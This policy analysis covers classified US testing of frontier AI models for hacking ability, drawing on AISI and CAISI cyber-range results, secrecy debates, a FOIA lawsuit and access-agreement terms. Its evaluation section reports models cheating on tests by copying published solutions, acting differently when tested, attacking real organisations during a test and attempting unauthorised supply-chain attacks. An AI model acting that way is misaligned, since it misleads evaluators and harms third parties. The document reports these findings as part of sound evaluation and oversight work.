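AISI's April evaluation of Mythos Preview gave outsiders government evidence for some of Anthropic's claims about the model. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the range called The Last Ones. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an attack on industrial equipment. This failure reveals little about its ability to attack such equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first.

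AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access. It did not extend that conclusion to well-defended networks, because its simulated network, The Last Ones, had no staff looking for intruders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview. On AISI's expert tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, while two slightly weaker models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 52.4 and 48.6 percent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The gap of under three points between the top two is too small to prove that either was better at hacking. Mythos Preview's score also differs by more than four points between the two reports, which is another reason not to read much into small differences.

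The testers also followed open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CAISI (2026) put China's DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in overall capability. The Decoder reports that the same model performed like a closed model from about five months earlier on AISI's short hacking tasks. In July, AISI estimated that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time of testing, trailed the frontier by four to seven months in hacking.

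That month UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent. It never reached the benchmark's highest level, at which an attacker can run any code, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. No successes in 41 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of about 7 percent, so Kimi K3 may have been able to reach that level occasionally.

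The Last Ones makes a convenient comparison because AISI kept using it:

| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete successes in 10 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 | AISI, April |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 | AISI, April |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | – | UK AISI and CAISI, July |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 | UK AISI and CAISI, July |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the top two | UK AISI and CAISI, July |

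The Last Ones was becoming too easy to distinguish the leading models from one another, and AISI had already promised harder ranges with real defences. It spent five months on one called Zero Energy (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and did not deliberately leave a way in.

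Each model started on a machine with hacking tools and a network connection, but no password for the network. It had to recover the scrambled password of the research division's main administrator. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did this in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

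The attacks were cheap. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

Zorz also lists what made the range easier to attack than a real company. It had automated protection on its machines but no security team. The testers had turned off a set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent updates. A mistake in the router's settings let the models appear to be inside the network from the start.

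The router mistake weakens the result, since an attacker would normally have to break into an outer machine first. It probably doesn't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol also attacked the range and made no progress. Twelve successes in twelve attempts also leave the true success rate uncertain, since a model that succeeds only 74 percent of the time would succeed in all twelve about one time in forty. Still, AISI had expected the range to last much longer.

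The newest published result, from 8 December, again concerns an open-weight model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models were about level on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Neither finished AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi K3.1 Pro from October, and Kimi's weights were released in November. A government that tests a closed model in June therefore gets a few months' warning of capabilities that anyone may be able to download, without safeguards the developer can enforce.

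### How a test can mislead

A model may have seen a benchmark's answers during training. Older public benchmarks are the most exposed, because people post solutions online and developers train new models on text from the web. A model that has memorized a solution looks more capable than it is. A model can also look up the answer during the test. NIST reports that CAISI caught GPT-5 doing this on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. The model downloaded another person's write-up and submitted the flag it found there. CAISI counted three such cases for GPT-5 and one for o3, another OpenAI model.

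CAISI found these cases by reading the models' transcripts, and would have missed them from the scores alone. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Using new, private tasks reduces the risk that a model has seen them in training, but a capable model may still find a shortcut that the testers overlooked.

A test can also become so easy that several models score near 100 percent, and then it can't show which is stronger or how fast they are improving. Mythos completed every task in Cybench, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford University's AI Index that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months". The NSA can still use an easy test to check whether a model has passed a fixed threshold, but not to measure how far the model exceeds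 it.

One remedy is to include tasks that no current model can do. The security testing company Irregular did this with FrontierCyber, which uses real systems sorted by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 percent), so later models have plenty of room to score higher.

Poor preparation produces the opposite error, because a vague prompt or a clumsy scaffold can make a strong model look weak. A determined attacker may well put more effort into both than a busy tester does. AISI acknowledged that a better scaffold, or a person steering the model, could have improved even the Zero Energy results. A low score is therefore stronger evidence of weak capability when the testers can show how hard they tried to raise it.

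Stopping too early has the same effect. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two ranges and found that each tenfold increase in computing raised performance by a roughly similar amount, with no plateau. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. The 2.5 million token limit that AISI applied to its easier tasks would have ended that run about 3 percent of the way through, and the model might have scored zero.

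No testing budget is large enough to prove that a model would never succeed. However, testers can match the budget to what a plausible attacker could spend and publish results at several budget levels. AISI has also released a tool that makes better use of a fixed budget by running more tests where results are uncertain and stopping where they are already precise.

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so a good score on a safety test does not guarantee good behaviour in use.

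Realistic tests can be dangerous. AISI gave models internet access in one cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the models used it against real people and organisations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October. The tighter controls make sense, but a model that can no longer download a tool may do worse in testing than it would for a real attacker.

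### Whether to test only for hacking

The order covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", for good practical reasons. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, and a hacking test has a clear result, since the model either recovers the password or doesn't. The government can also act on the result. If a model finds a flaw in a browser, the browser's maker can fix it before the public gets the model.

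Biological threats have no such quick fix. If a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, a month's notice would not be enough time to develop and distribute a vaccine, so the government would have to ask the developer for stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The danger is also harder to test directly, because no responsible tester would have a novice make the virus to see whether the model's advice worked.

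Testers therefore rely on partial evidence. AISI gave chemistry and biology questions to people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 48 percent in chemistry and 38 percent in biology. Models have since scored far higher than these experts in biology. AISI cautions that a model needs more than knowledge to replace a skilled colleague in the laboratory, so it also tests whether models can write experimental procedures and work out why an experiment failed.

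Biology tests are less conclusive than capture-the-flag hacking exercises, but they are worth running because a model that is poor at hacking could still give expert help with a pathogen. The United States already has some of the necessary experience. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison.

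Loss of control is harder to set a threshold for, because it concerns what a model tends to do without permission as well as what it can do, and its behaviour can change with the situation. AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that a different simulation recorded fewer serious warnings for Astra (34 in 54,218 tasks) than for its predecessor, OpenAI's Sol (73).

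In October 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds pressed the administration in a letter to widen federal testing. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they asked for more rigorous tests of security threats and of sandbox evasion, meaning a model's attempts to get out of the closed environment in which testers run it. Escaping a sandbox takes hacking skill, so the NSA could add such tasks without stretching the order's wording very far.

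A wider scheme would cost more and take longer, and 30 days is already tight when one attempt on the range can take most of two days. It would also need a separate threshold for each domain. If officials averaged the results, a model that scored 90 percent in biology and 20 percent in hacking would average 55 and fall below a threshold of 60. CAISI is better suited than the NSA to run a biology test, and the threshold for that test could start low while the evidence remains indirect. For loss of control, testers could report their observations without a threshold until different simulations begin to produce similar results.

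## Deciding what to keep classified

The agencies have to decide whether to disclose the tasks, the threshold, a model's results, the list of covered models and the rules of the process. Executive Order 14409 calls for a "classified benchmarking process", which covers the tasks. The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order doesn't classify the rules, but the White House has withheld them.

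Information is classified when an official formally decides that its release would harm national security, and someone who leaks it can go to prison. A government that only wants to keep its test questions out of training data can leave them unpublished, as an exam board does, without classifying them.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the tasks. The NSA gathers intelligence by getting into foreign computer systems, so it may know of software flaws that the software's makers have missed. A task built around one of those flaws would reveal it. A task modelled on a foreign hacking group could reveal how closely the agency had been watching the group. Intelligence agencies withhold such information to protect their sources and methods. Even a task that uses no intelligence can be dangerous to publish, because a realistic task with a worked solution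 is a set of instructions for an attack. Published tasks also end up in training data and inflate later scores.

If the test is classified, nobody outside the government can repeat it. Outsiders could learn about the router mistake in AISI's Zero Energy range because the institute writes publicly about its work. If the NSA made a similar mistake, a developer might accept a wrong designation and never find out why. The agencies could partly address this problem without revealing any tasks by publishing the number of tasks, the limits on attempts and tokens, and the margin of error.

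The case for a secret threshold is weaker, because a pass mark of 60 percent means little to anyone who hasn't seen the tasks. A developer that knew the mark might still train its model to score just below it, and a foreign government might infer what American networks can withstand. But if the threshold is secret, Halden, the invented company, can't tell while training a model whether to plan for a review. If the NSA designates the model, Halden can't argue that the score was within the margin of error, because it may know neither the score nor the mark. The NSA could also move the threshold, for good reasons or as a favour to somebody, without the public noticing.

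IAPS, an AI policy think tank, pointed out after the signing that the order doesn't specify which factors will determine the threshold or how much of this the government will make public. One compromise would be to describe the threshold publicly in words, as OpenAI does for its "Critical" level, and classify only the number.

Whether to classify a model's results depends mostly on timing. Before release, thieves could use a high score to choose which model to steal, and a description of how the testers got past its refusals would help others do the same. Competitors would also like to see the results. Most of these reasons for secrecy lapse once the developer has fixed the refusals and put the model on sale. A hospital choosing between two models would still want to know how they performed. If the results stayed classified, Halden could advertise that the government had tested its model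 without mentioning what the testers found. AISI published its scores for Mythos Preview in the same month that Anthropic announced the model, which suggests that a government can release results quickly and still protect its tasks.

The case for keeping the list of covered models secret also weakens after a model's release. Listing an unreleased model would alert spies and competitors to its existence. After release, hiding the list mainly prevents anyone from checking whether the government treats similar models alike. Suppose the NSA covers Halden's model but not a competitor's equally capable one. If both companies always cooperate, Halden loses up to a month to the review while its competitor loses no time, and Halden has no way to find out.

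The case for secrecy is weakest for the rules of the process, which cover who can take part, how long a review lasts, which officials see the model and what happens when the two sides disagree. None of this would help an attacker much. Officials could remove the few details that might, such as where the government stores the models and how it screens staff. Companies need to read the rules before they can sensibly agree to them, and the public needs to read them to tell whether officials follow them.

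### How a classified test works

Suppose the NSA wants to run classified tasks on Halden's next model. If the testers used Halden's ordinary online service, the tasks would pass through the company's servers, where employees without security clearances might read them in the logs. Halden therefore has to send the model's weights to a government facility, or run the model on computers approved for classified work.

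The weights need protection as well. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. Under the testing framework, the government would store models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used them, according to people who described it to Axios.

The testers need a reason to see the particular material and a clearance, which requires a background investigation. Investigations can take months, and the government generally clears only American citizens, so an agency can't bring in a foreign specialist the week a new model arrives. Secure facilities usually have no connection to the public internet, so testers have to load in advance any tools the model might need. Otherwise they may underestimate how much it could help an attacker with ordinary internet access.

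The order leaves the agencies to decide what Halden may know. They might tell Halden only that its model qualifies, or also give it a score, or hand over a full record of what the model did. A Halden employee with a clearance could read the classified report in a secure room, but couldn't share it with an uncleared colleague who had to fix the problem. Many AI researchers are not American citizens, so at some companies that colleague might be unable to get a clearance.

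Intelligence agencies partly solve this problem by writing a short unclassified version of a report, below what they call a tear line, for people who need the conclusion but not the source. The NSA could tell Halden that its model stops refusing when a user spreads a request over several messages, without saying which system the testers had asked it to attack. This works well for faults in safeguards, because the fault is in the model, but less well for capability scores, which Halden can't interpret without knowing something about the tasks.

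### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

The Biden administration tried to separate classified from unclassified testing. Its National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024 made the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) the main point of contact for developers. The text, available in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), assigned the institute voluntary unclassified testing for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act on their own. Other agencies were to run voluntary classified tests in the fields they knew best.

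Biden gave the NSA 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, had the same time to work on tests for nuclear and radiological risks. It had to arrange the technical and legal means to move companies' models into its facilities quickly, and to finish its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. The evaluation had to cover the model as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is extra training that might bring out more of its abilities.

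For chemical and biological threats, Biden asked for a plan within 210 days for classified tests. He gave the Energy Department 270 days to set up a pilot project with the expertise and facilities to run them. The plan had to consider how to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for an attempt to develop weapons. Secrecy makes that mistake more likely, because a foreign government that learns of a classified American project on pathogens can't easily verify that its purpose is defensive.

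The memorandum also required any agency that tested a model to send its results to the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If the institute or another agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer. The institute and the Energy Department each had to report to the president at least once a year on their findings and on whether their own methods were adequate. Biden did not require them to send those reports to Congress or the public, so the system provided a check only within the executive branch.

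The 120-day deadlines fell on 21 February 2025, a month after Biden left office. Trump had already revoked Biden's 2023 executive order, but he left the memorandum formally in place until 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued that day, three days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum and the guidance based on it. The White House called the old memorandum outdated and said it had burdened the government's use of AI with "ideological mandates".

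NSPM-11 is mainly about giving AI to soldiers and intelligence officers. It gave the NSA's director, the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods "at appropriate classification levels", but these appear to be for systems that the national security agencies use themselves. Executive Order 14409 keeps classified hacking tests but reduces the Commerce Department to a consulting role. Neither document restores the annual reports or the specific duty to test for nuclear risks, and the order doesn't require a report to Congress.

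### The unpublished framework

On Monday 3 August 2026, a White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework was complete. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the benchmarks and thresholds were classified at that point, and the framework was unclassified but not public. The official explained that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

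Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. But on the morning of 4 August, Semafor wrote that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be right if the three companies had seen an early draft but not the finished text.

Officials went through the framework with companies at the White House later that day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" among those present, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would receive the details. Officials nevertheless told the companies that they would hold a public event later that month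 to promote the framework, people familiar with the meeting told Semafor.

Much of what outsiders know about the text comes from leaks. Axios reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of the last two terms. By contrast, the order covers models that meet a classified hacking threshold, whether or not they are open. Several officials would share the review, rather than one agency handling it. People briefed on the framework also said the government encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

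Critics of the secrecy came from both parties. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

Five Democratic senators also wrote to the administration to ask about the public process and standards for deciding that a model was dangerous enough to restrict. Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) announced the letter on 4 August. The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary", in Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). MeriTalk quotes their view that a rigorous process ultimately "requires a statutory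 framework". Gillibrand sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee and another signatory, Mark Warner, is its vice chair, according to Office of Senator Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Both can see classified material in those roles, so they were asking for rules that companies and the public could read too.

On 9 September, 28 organisations signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asked Trump to publish the framework. They included the free-market group Americans for Prosperity and, on the left, Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. The organisations accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but wanted the standards, requirements, structure and operational details released. They also argued that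 Congress could not write good laws on frontier AI without seeing how the administration was already handling it.

The text was still unpublished by 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) includes among the unknowns which models the text covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A British official planning to test an American model would want to know whether such sharing was allowed.

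### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists the defendants as the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The group also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would take effect before the case was decided.

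Allen argues for disclosure partly because of the administration's record. He argues that the administration has used regulatory power to play companies off against one another and has punished AI companies for limiting how the government may use their products. That history is a good reason not to rely on officials' word, though it doesn't prove that they misuse the framework. Allen goes too far in claiming that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products, since the order lets a developer decline the review.

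The first documents arrived within two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages from the science office, almost entirely blacked out. They revealed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead counsel, told Marcus that secret rules known only to a few powerful people were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", as well as for avoidable mistakes.

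On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework itself, the documents naming trusted partners, the records on legal authority, and the terms that AI companies had received for joining GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws. It reached an agreement with the government that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information reported on 2 November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

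The refusal came in a letter dated 30 October with an index of what the government was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the contents:

| Record | Pages | Date | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
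| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners officials had cleared | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects classified information, and exemption 3 protects material that another statute makes confidential. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as that statute here. The act encourages companies to tell the government about cyber threats. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, and exemption 5 protects legal advice, internal deliberations and communications with the president.

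The exemption 1 claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps only part of it is classified, officials classified it later, or the official spoke imprecisely. If the whole text is classified, the White House should be able to explain how it briefed company staff on it, since some of them probably lacked clearances. Exemption 5 also fits a finished policy poorly, because its protection for internal deliberations mainly covers advice that officials give before a decision. Its protection for presidential communications might be a better argument for withholding the framework.

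The government also said that it could not separate out and release any part of the 60 pages. That seems doubtful for the seven-page framework. The order has already made public the 30-day period, the kinds of confidentiality terms and the role of trusted partners, and the framework probably repeats some of this because it covers the same process.

The government has a better argument for withholding the messages about trusted partners. It told Protect Democracy that the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes, and a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would interest thieves. But Anthropic itself named its eleven launch partners for Mythos, so disclosure can't always be dangerous. Officials were clearing partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework that was supposed to govern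 how partners were chosen.

The government cited only the draft order of 24 May, written three days after Trump called off the first signing, as the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds in the documents it reviewed. The administration is not known to have released the framework since then.

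### Whether secret rules favour large companies

The coalition argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes the same argument. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions.

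A briefing could help a company in several ways. The company could set up secure storage and draft its contracts before finishing a model, while an unbriefed competitor would have to start when its model was ready. Labs that commented on the draft could steer it towards procedures they already followed. If banks or hospitals began to expect a government review, a company that didn't know how to get one would lose sales. Semafor reported that some in the industry worried unbriefed companies would stay out for lack of information, which would leave the government with a narrower view of the market.

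The administration has some answers. The White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Forlini's account of the meeting supports this. The order lets any developer ask whether its model qualifies. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework also exempts open models. Many companies with less advanced models are likely to fall outside it too. Most small developers therefore have no review to prepare for, and the largest labs bear most of the delay.

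After these replies, the claim still holds, but for fewer developers. An open-source developer probably loses little by not seeing rules that exempt it, though it knows about the exemption only from press reports. The company with the most to lose is one that sells closed models and is about to reach the frontier for the first time. It can't tell whether its next model will count as state of the art, because the framework reportedly doesn't define the term clearly. Unlike the established labs, it also hasn't been through a review. There is no public evidence so far that such a company has lost a customer or delayed a launch because of the secrecy. Still, the government could remove the disadvantage by publishing the rules, and apart from general claims in its letter, it hasn't explained what harm that would do.

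### Ways to limit the secrecy

The simplest remedy is to publish the process and put the sensitive parts in a classified annex. Biden's memorandum had one, and Trump ordered one for NSPM-11. The framework's annex could hold the threshold, the storage sites and the staff-screening methods. Companies could then read the terms before deciding whether to take part. They would still have to trust the government's assurance that the tests were sound.

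People with access to classified information could check the tests. The congressional intelligence committees could ask for every designation and the score behind it, and the NSA's inspector general could examine whether the director had applied the same threshold to similar models. Either might catch favouritism that outsiders couldn't see. But committee members have little time and few technical staff, and they can't tell the public most of what they learn. An inspector general works inside the agency and may know more about procedure than about AI. Outside experts with clearances, such as those at the research centres that Liu proposed, would judge the tasks themselves better.

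If agencies published a model's results after a delay, ordinary researchers could do some of the checking. Security researchers often do something similar when they give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. The right delay depends on how long secrecy is useful. The best open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by only a few months, so anyone may soon be able to download a model of similar ability and test it themselves. After that, hiding the original score protects very little. A task based on a secret flaw stays sensitive for as long as the flaw works, so the NSA could withhold those few tasks and publish the others when it retires them.

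If an agency delays publishing a result, it needs to set the release date in advance and give a written reason for any extension, which cleared reviewers could check. Otherwise the agency could keep postponing results it finds embarrassing. The framework's rules don't need a delay, because companies have to know them when deciding whether to submit a model, before the review begins.

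## Giving the government early access to a model

A developer that decides to take part has to agree with officials on what "access" means. In August 2026 Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at an event in Maryland that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that this could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or getting access to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any company had given the NSA an unreleased model.

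### The 30-day window in section 3(b)

Section 3(b) of Executive Order 14409 tells the agencies to design a framework with three parts, all optional for developers:

- Under 3(b)(i), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model.
- Under 3(b)(ii), it can let officials use a covered frontier model early, starting at most 30 days ahead of the planned release to "other trusted partners".
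- Under 3(b)(iii), it can work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does. Much of the press coverage missed this. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) put the access 30 days before public release, as did Forlini. The word "other" suggests that the order treats the government as the first trusted partner.

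Suppose Halden, the invented company, plans to give its model to partners on 1 April and to the public on 4 May. Under the order, the government can have the model from 2 March, 30 days before the partners and nine weeks before the public. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, the government would get it on 4 April, three days after the partners.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so Halden could offer ten days. The order has no rule for a developer that skips the partner stage, but the sensible reading is to count back from the first release to anyone outside the company and the government.

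Section 3(b)(i) has no time limit, so any tests under it could start long before the 30 days begin. If Halden wants a firm limit on the total time, it has to negotiate one.

### The terms of an access agreement

The order requires "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, along with rules on use and nondisclosure. It doesn't specify any of them, so the details depend on the framework and on what each developer signs.

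The agreement should first identify the version that officials will test. Halden can do this with a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. Officials prefer nearly finished models, whose test results are more likely to hold for the product that customers get, but testing that late leaves the developer little time to fix anything. Testing an early version leaves more time, but the results are less likely to hold because the developer will go on training the model.

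Halden must next choose whether to give officials access through its online service or hand over the weights. If officials use the online service, the weights stay in one place and Halden can withdraw access at any time. Agencies worry about losing access. Defense One reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during the company's export-control dispute with the administration. Handing over the weights prevents such a cutoff and keeps classified tasks off Halden's servers, but it gives thieves a second place to steal the model from. As a compromise, Halden could install an encrypted copy on a machine inside a government building, which would let officials run the model but make it harder to copy.

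Officials need the model both with and without its safeguards. The version without safeguards would be more dangerous if it leaked, so Halden could reasonably insist that fewer people use it and that officials delete it as soon as the capability tests end.

The agreement also needs start and end dates. The order counts back from the date the developer plans to release the model to partners, but that release may be delayed. If Halden postponed it by three weeks, officials might expect to keep the model for seven weeks, while Halden might expect it back after 30 days.

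An agency might use a powerful model for more than testing it. The NSA already uses versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to assess how well it can find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. A developer that objects to some military uses, as Anthropic does, would want the early access agreement to allow only evaluation and require a separate contract for any other use.

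One reported term limits who can use the model during the review. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) says "employees" would have limited access, without saying whose. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. On that reading, Halden's engineers might have to stop using their best model for a month, which would be expensive if it writes much of the company's code. The limit would also reduce risk, since a model can cause harm inside a company before anyone outside has it. But Axios mentions the limit alongside secure storage and access logs, so it may apply only to the copy the government holds. A company should get the scope of the limit settled in writing before it signs.

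The developer will want officials to delete the weights when early access ends, along with any copies they have trained further. Transcripts will be harder to recover, because a transcript of a classified task is probably classified too, and the developer may be unable to read it. The agreement can still limit how long the agency keeps transcripts and forbid it to use them to train another model.

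Intellectual property covers more than the model's design. If the model finds a flaw in a widely used browser during testing, Halden will probably want the browser's maker to fix it, but an intelligence agency might prefer to keep the flaw secret and exploit it. The agreement could require officials to report such flaws to the maker or to the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse within a set number of days.

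The last term concerns the people who handle the model. A tester could steal it or leave to work for a competitor, and outside contractors may already work for one. Background checks and access logs help guard against theft. Halden could also ask for a list of the contractors and the right to object to any with a conflict of interest. Federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority can face criminal charges, but prosecuting them wouldn't restore the company's lead over its competitors.

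### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI had agreements of this kind long before Trump's order. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes some of the terms. CAISI can test models before and after release and do research with the companies. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testers from other agencies can take part, with advice from the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities. The announcement doesn't mention how long access lasts, what CAISI may keep or what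 a company can do about a leak.

At the time, NIST called CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. Four weeks later, Trump's order gave CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, only a consulting role in the new process. The order doesn't cancel CAISI's agreements, so a company such as OpenAI may now deal with the government under both arrangements. The agreements cover national security risks in general and continue after a model's release, while the order's process covers only hacking and its access period ends when partners get the model.

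NSA staff could run classified tests under a company's agreement with CAISI. The company would not have to negotiate a second agreement, but it might not want an intelligence agency involved when it had agreed to testing by a civilian standards body.

Some members of Congress dislike the move towards the security agencies. Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill to put oversight under civilian leadership, and Nolan quotes her as saying that oversight belongs "where it can be seen and questioned". The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office addressed reports that CAISI had to stop publishing its findings, and noted that the reports came soon after Trump ordered a classified process. If the reports are right, the public has lost its main source of American government test results while much of the testing is becoming secret.

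### A 30-day review, day by day

Suppose Halden delivers its model on 2 March, 30 days before its partners are due to receive it. A realistic schedule might look like this:

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Officials check the hash, install the model and confirm that it performs as it does at Halden |
| 4–6 | Testers do trial runs and adjust the scaffold |
| 7–16 | Testers run the hacking tasks and cyber ranges without safeguards |
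| 17–22 | Specialists try to get past the safeguards |
| 23–25 | Testers read transcripts for cheating and repeat doubtful results |
| 26–28 | Halden receives the draft findings and replies |
| 29–30 | Officials finish the report and delete the weights |

The schedule leaves little spare time. Ten runs, each as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range, would take almost 18 days if testers did them one after another. Testers can do them at the same time only if they have enough computers approved for classified work.

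Suppose that Halden delivers ten days late and keeps its 1 April date. Installation, trial runs, checking and reporting still need 14 days, so the main tests shrink from 16 days to 6. A delay of a third of the window has cut testing time by more than 60 percent. If the testers cut the attempts at a range from ten to four, a model that succeeds one time in five has a 41 percent chance of failing every attempt, up from 11 percent, and they could easily conclude wrongly that it lacks the capability.

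Officials could ask Halden to postpone the release, but Halden could refuse. The two would do better to agree in advance that the early-access period starts when the model is running properly on the government's machines, and that the partner release moves back a day for each day delivery is late.

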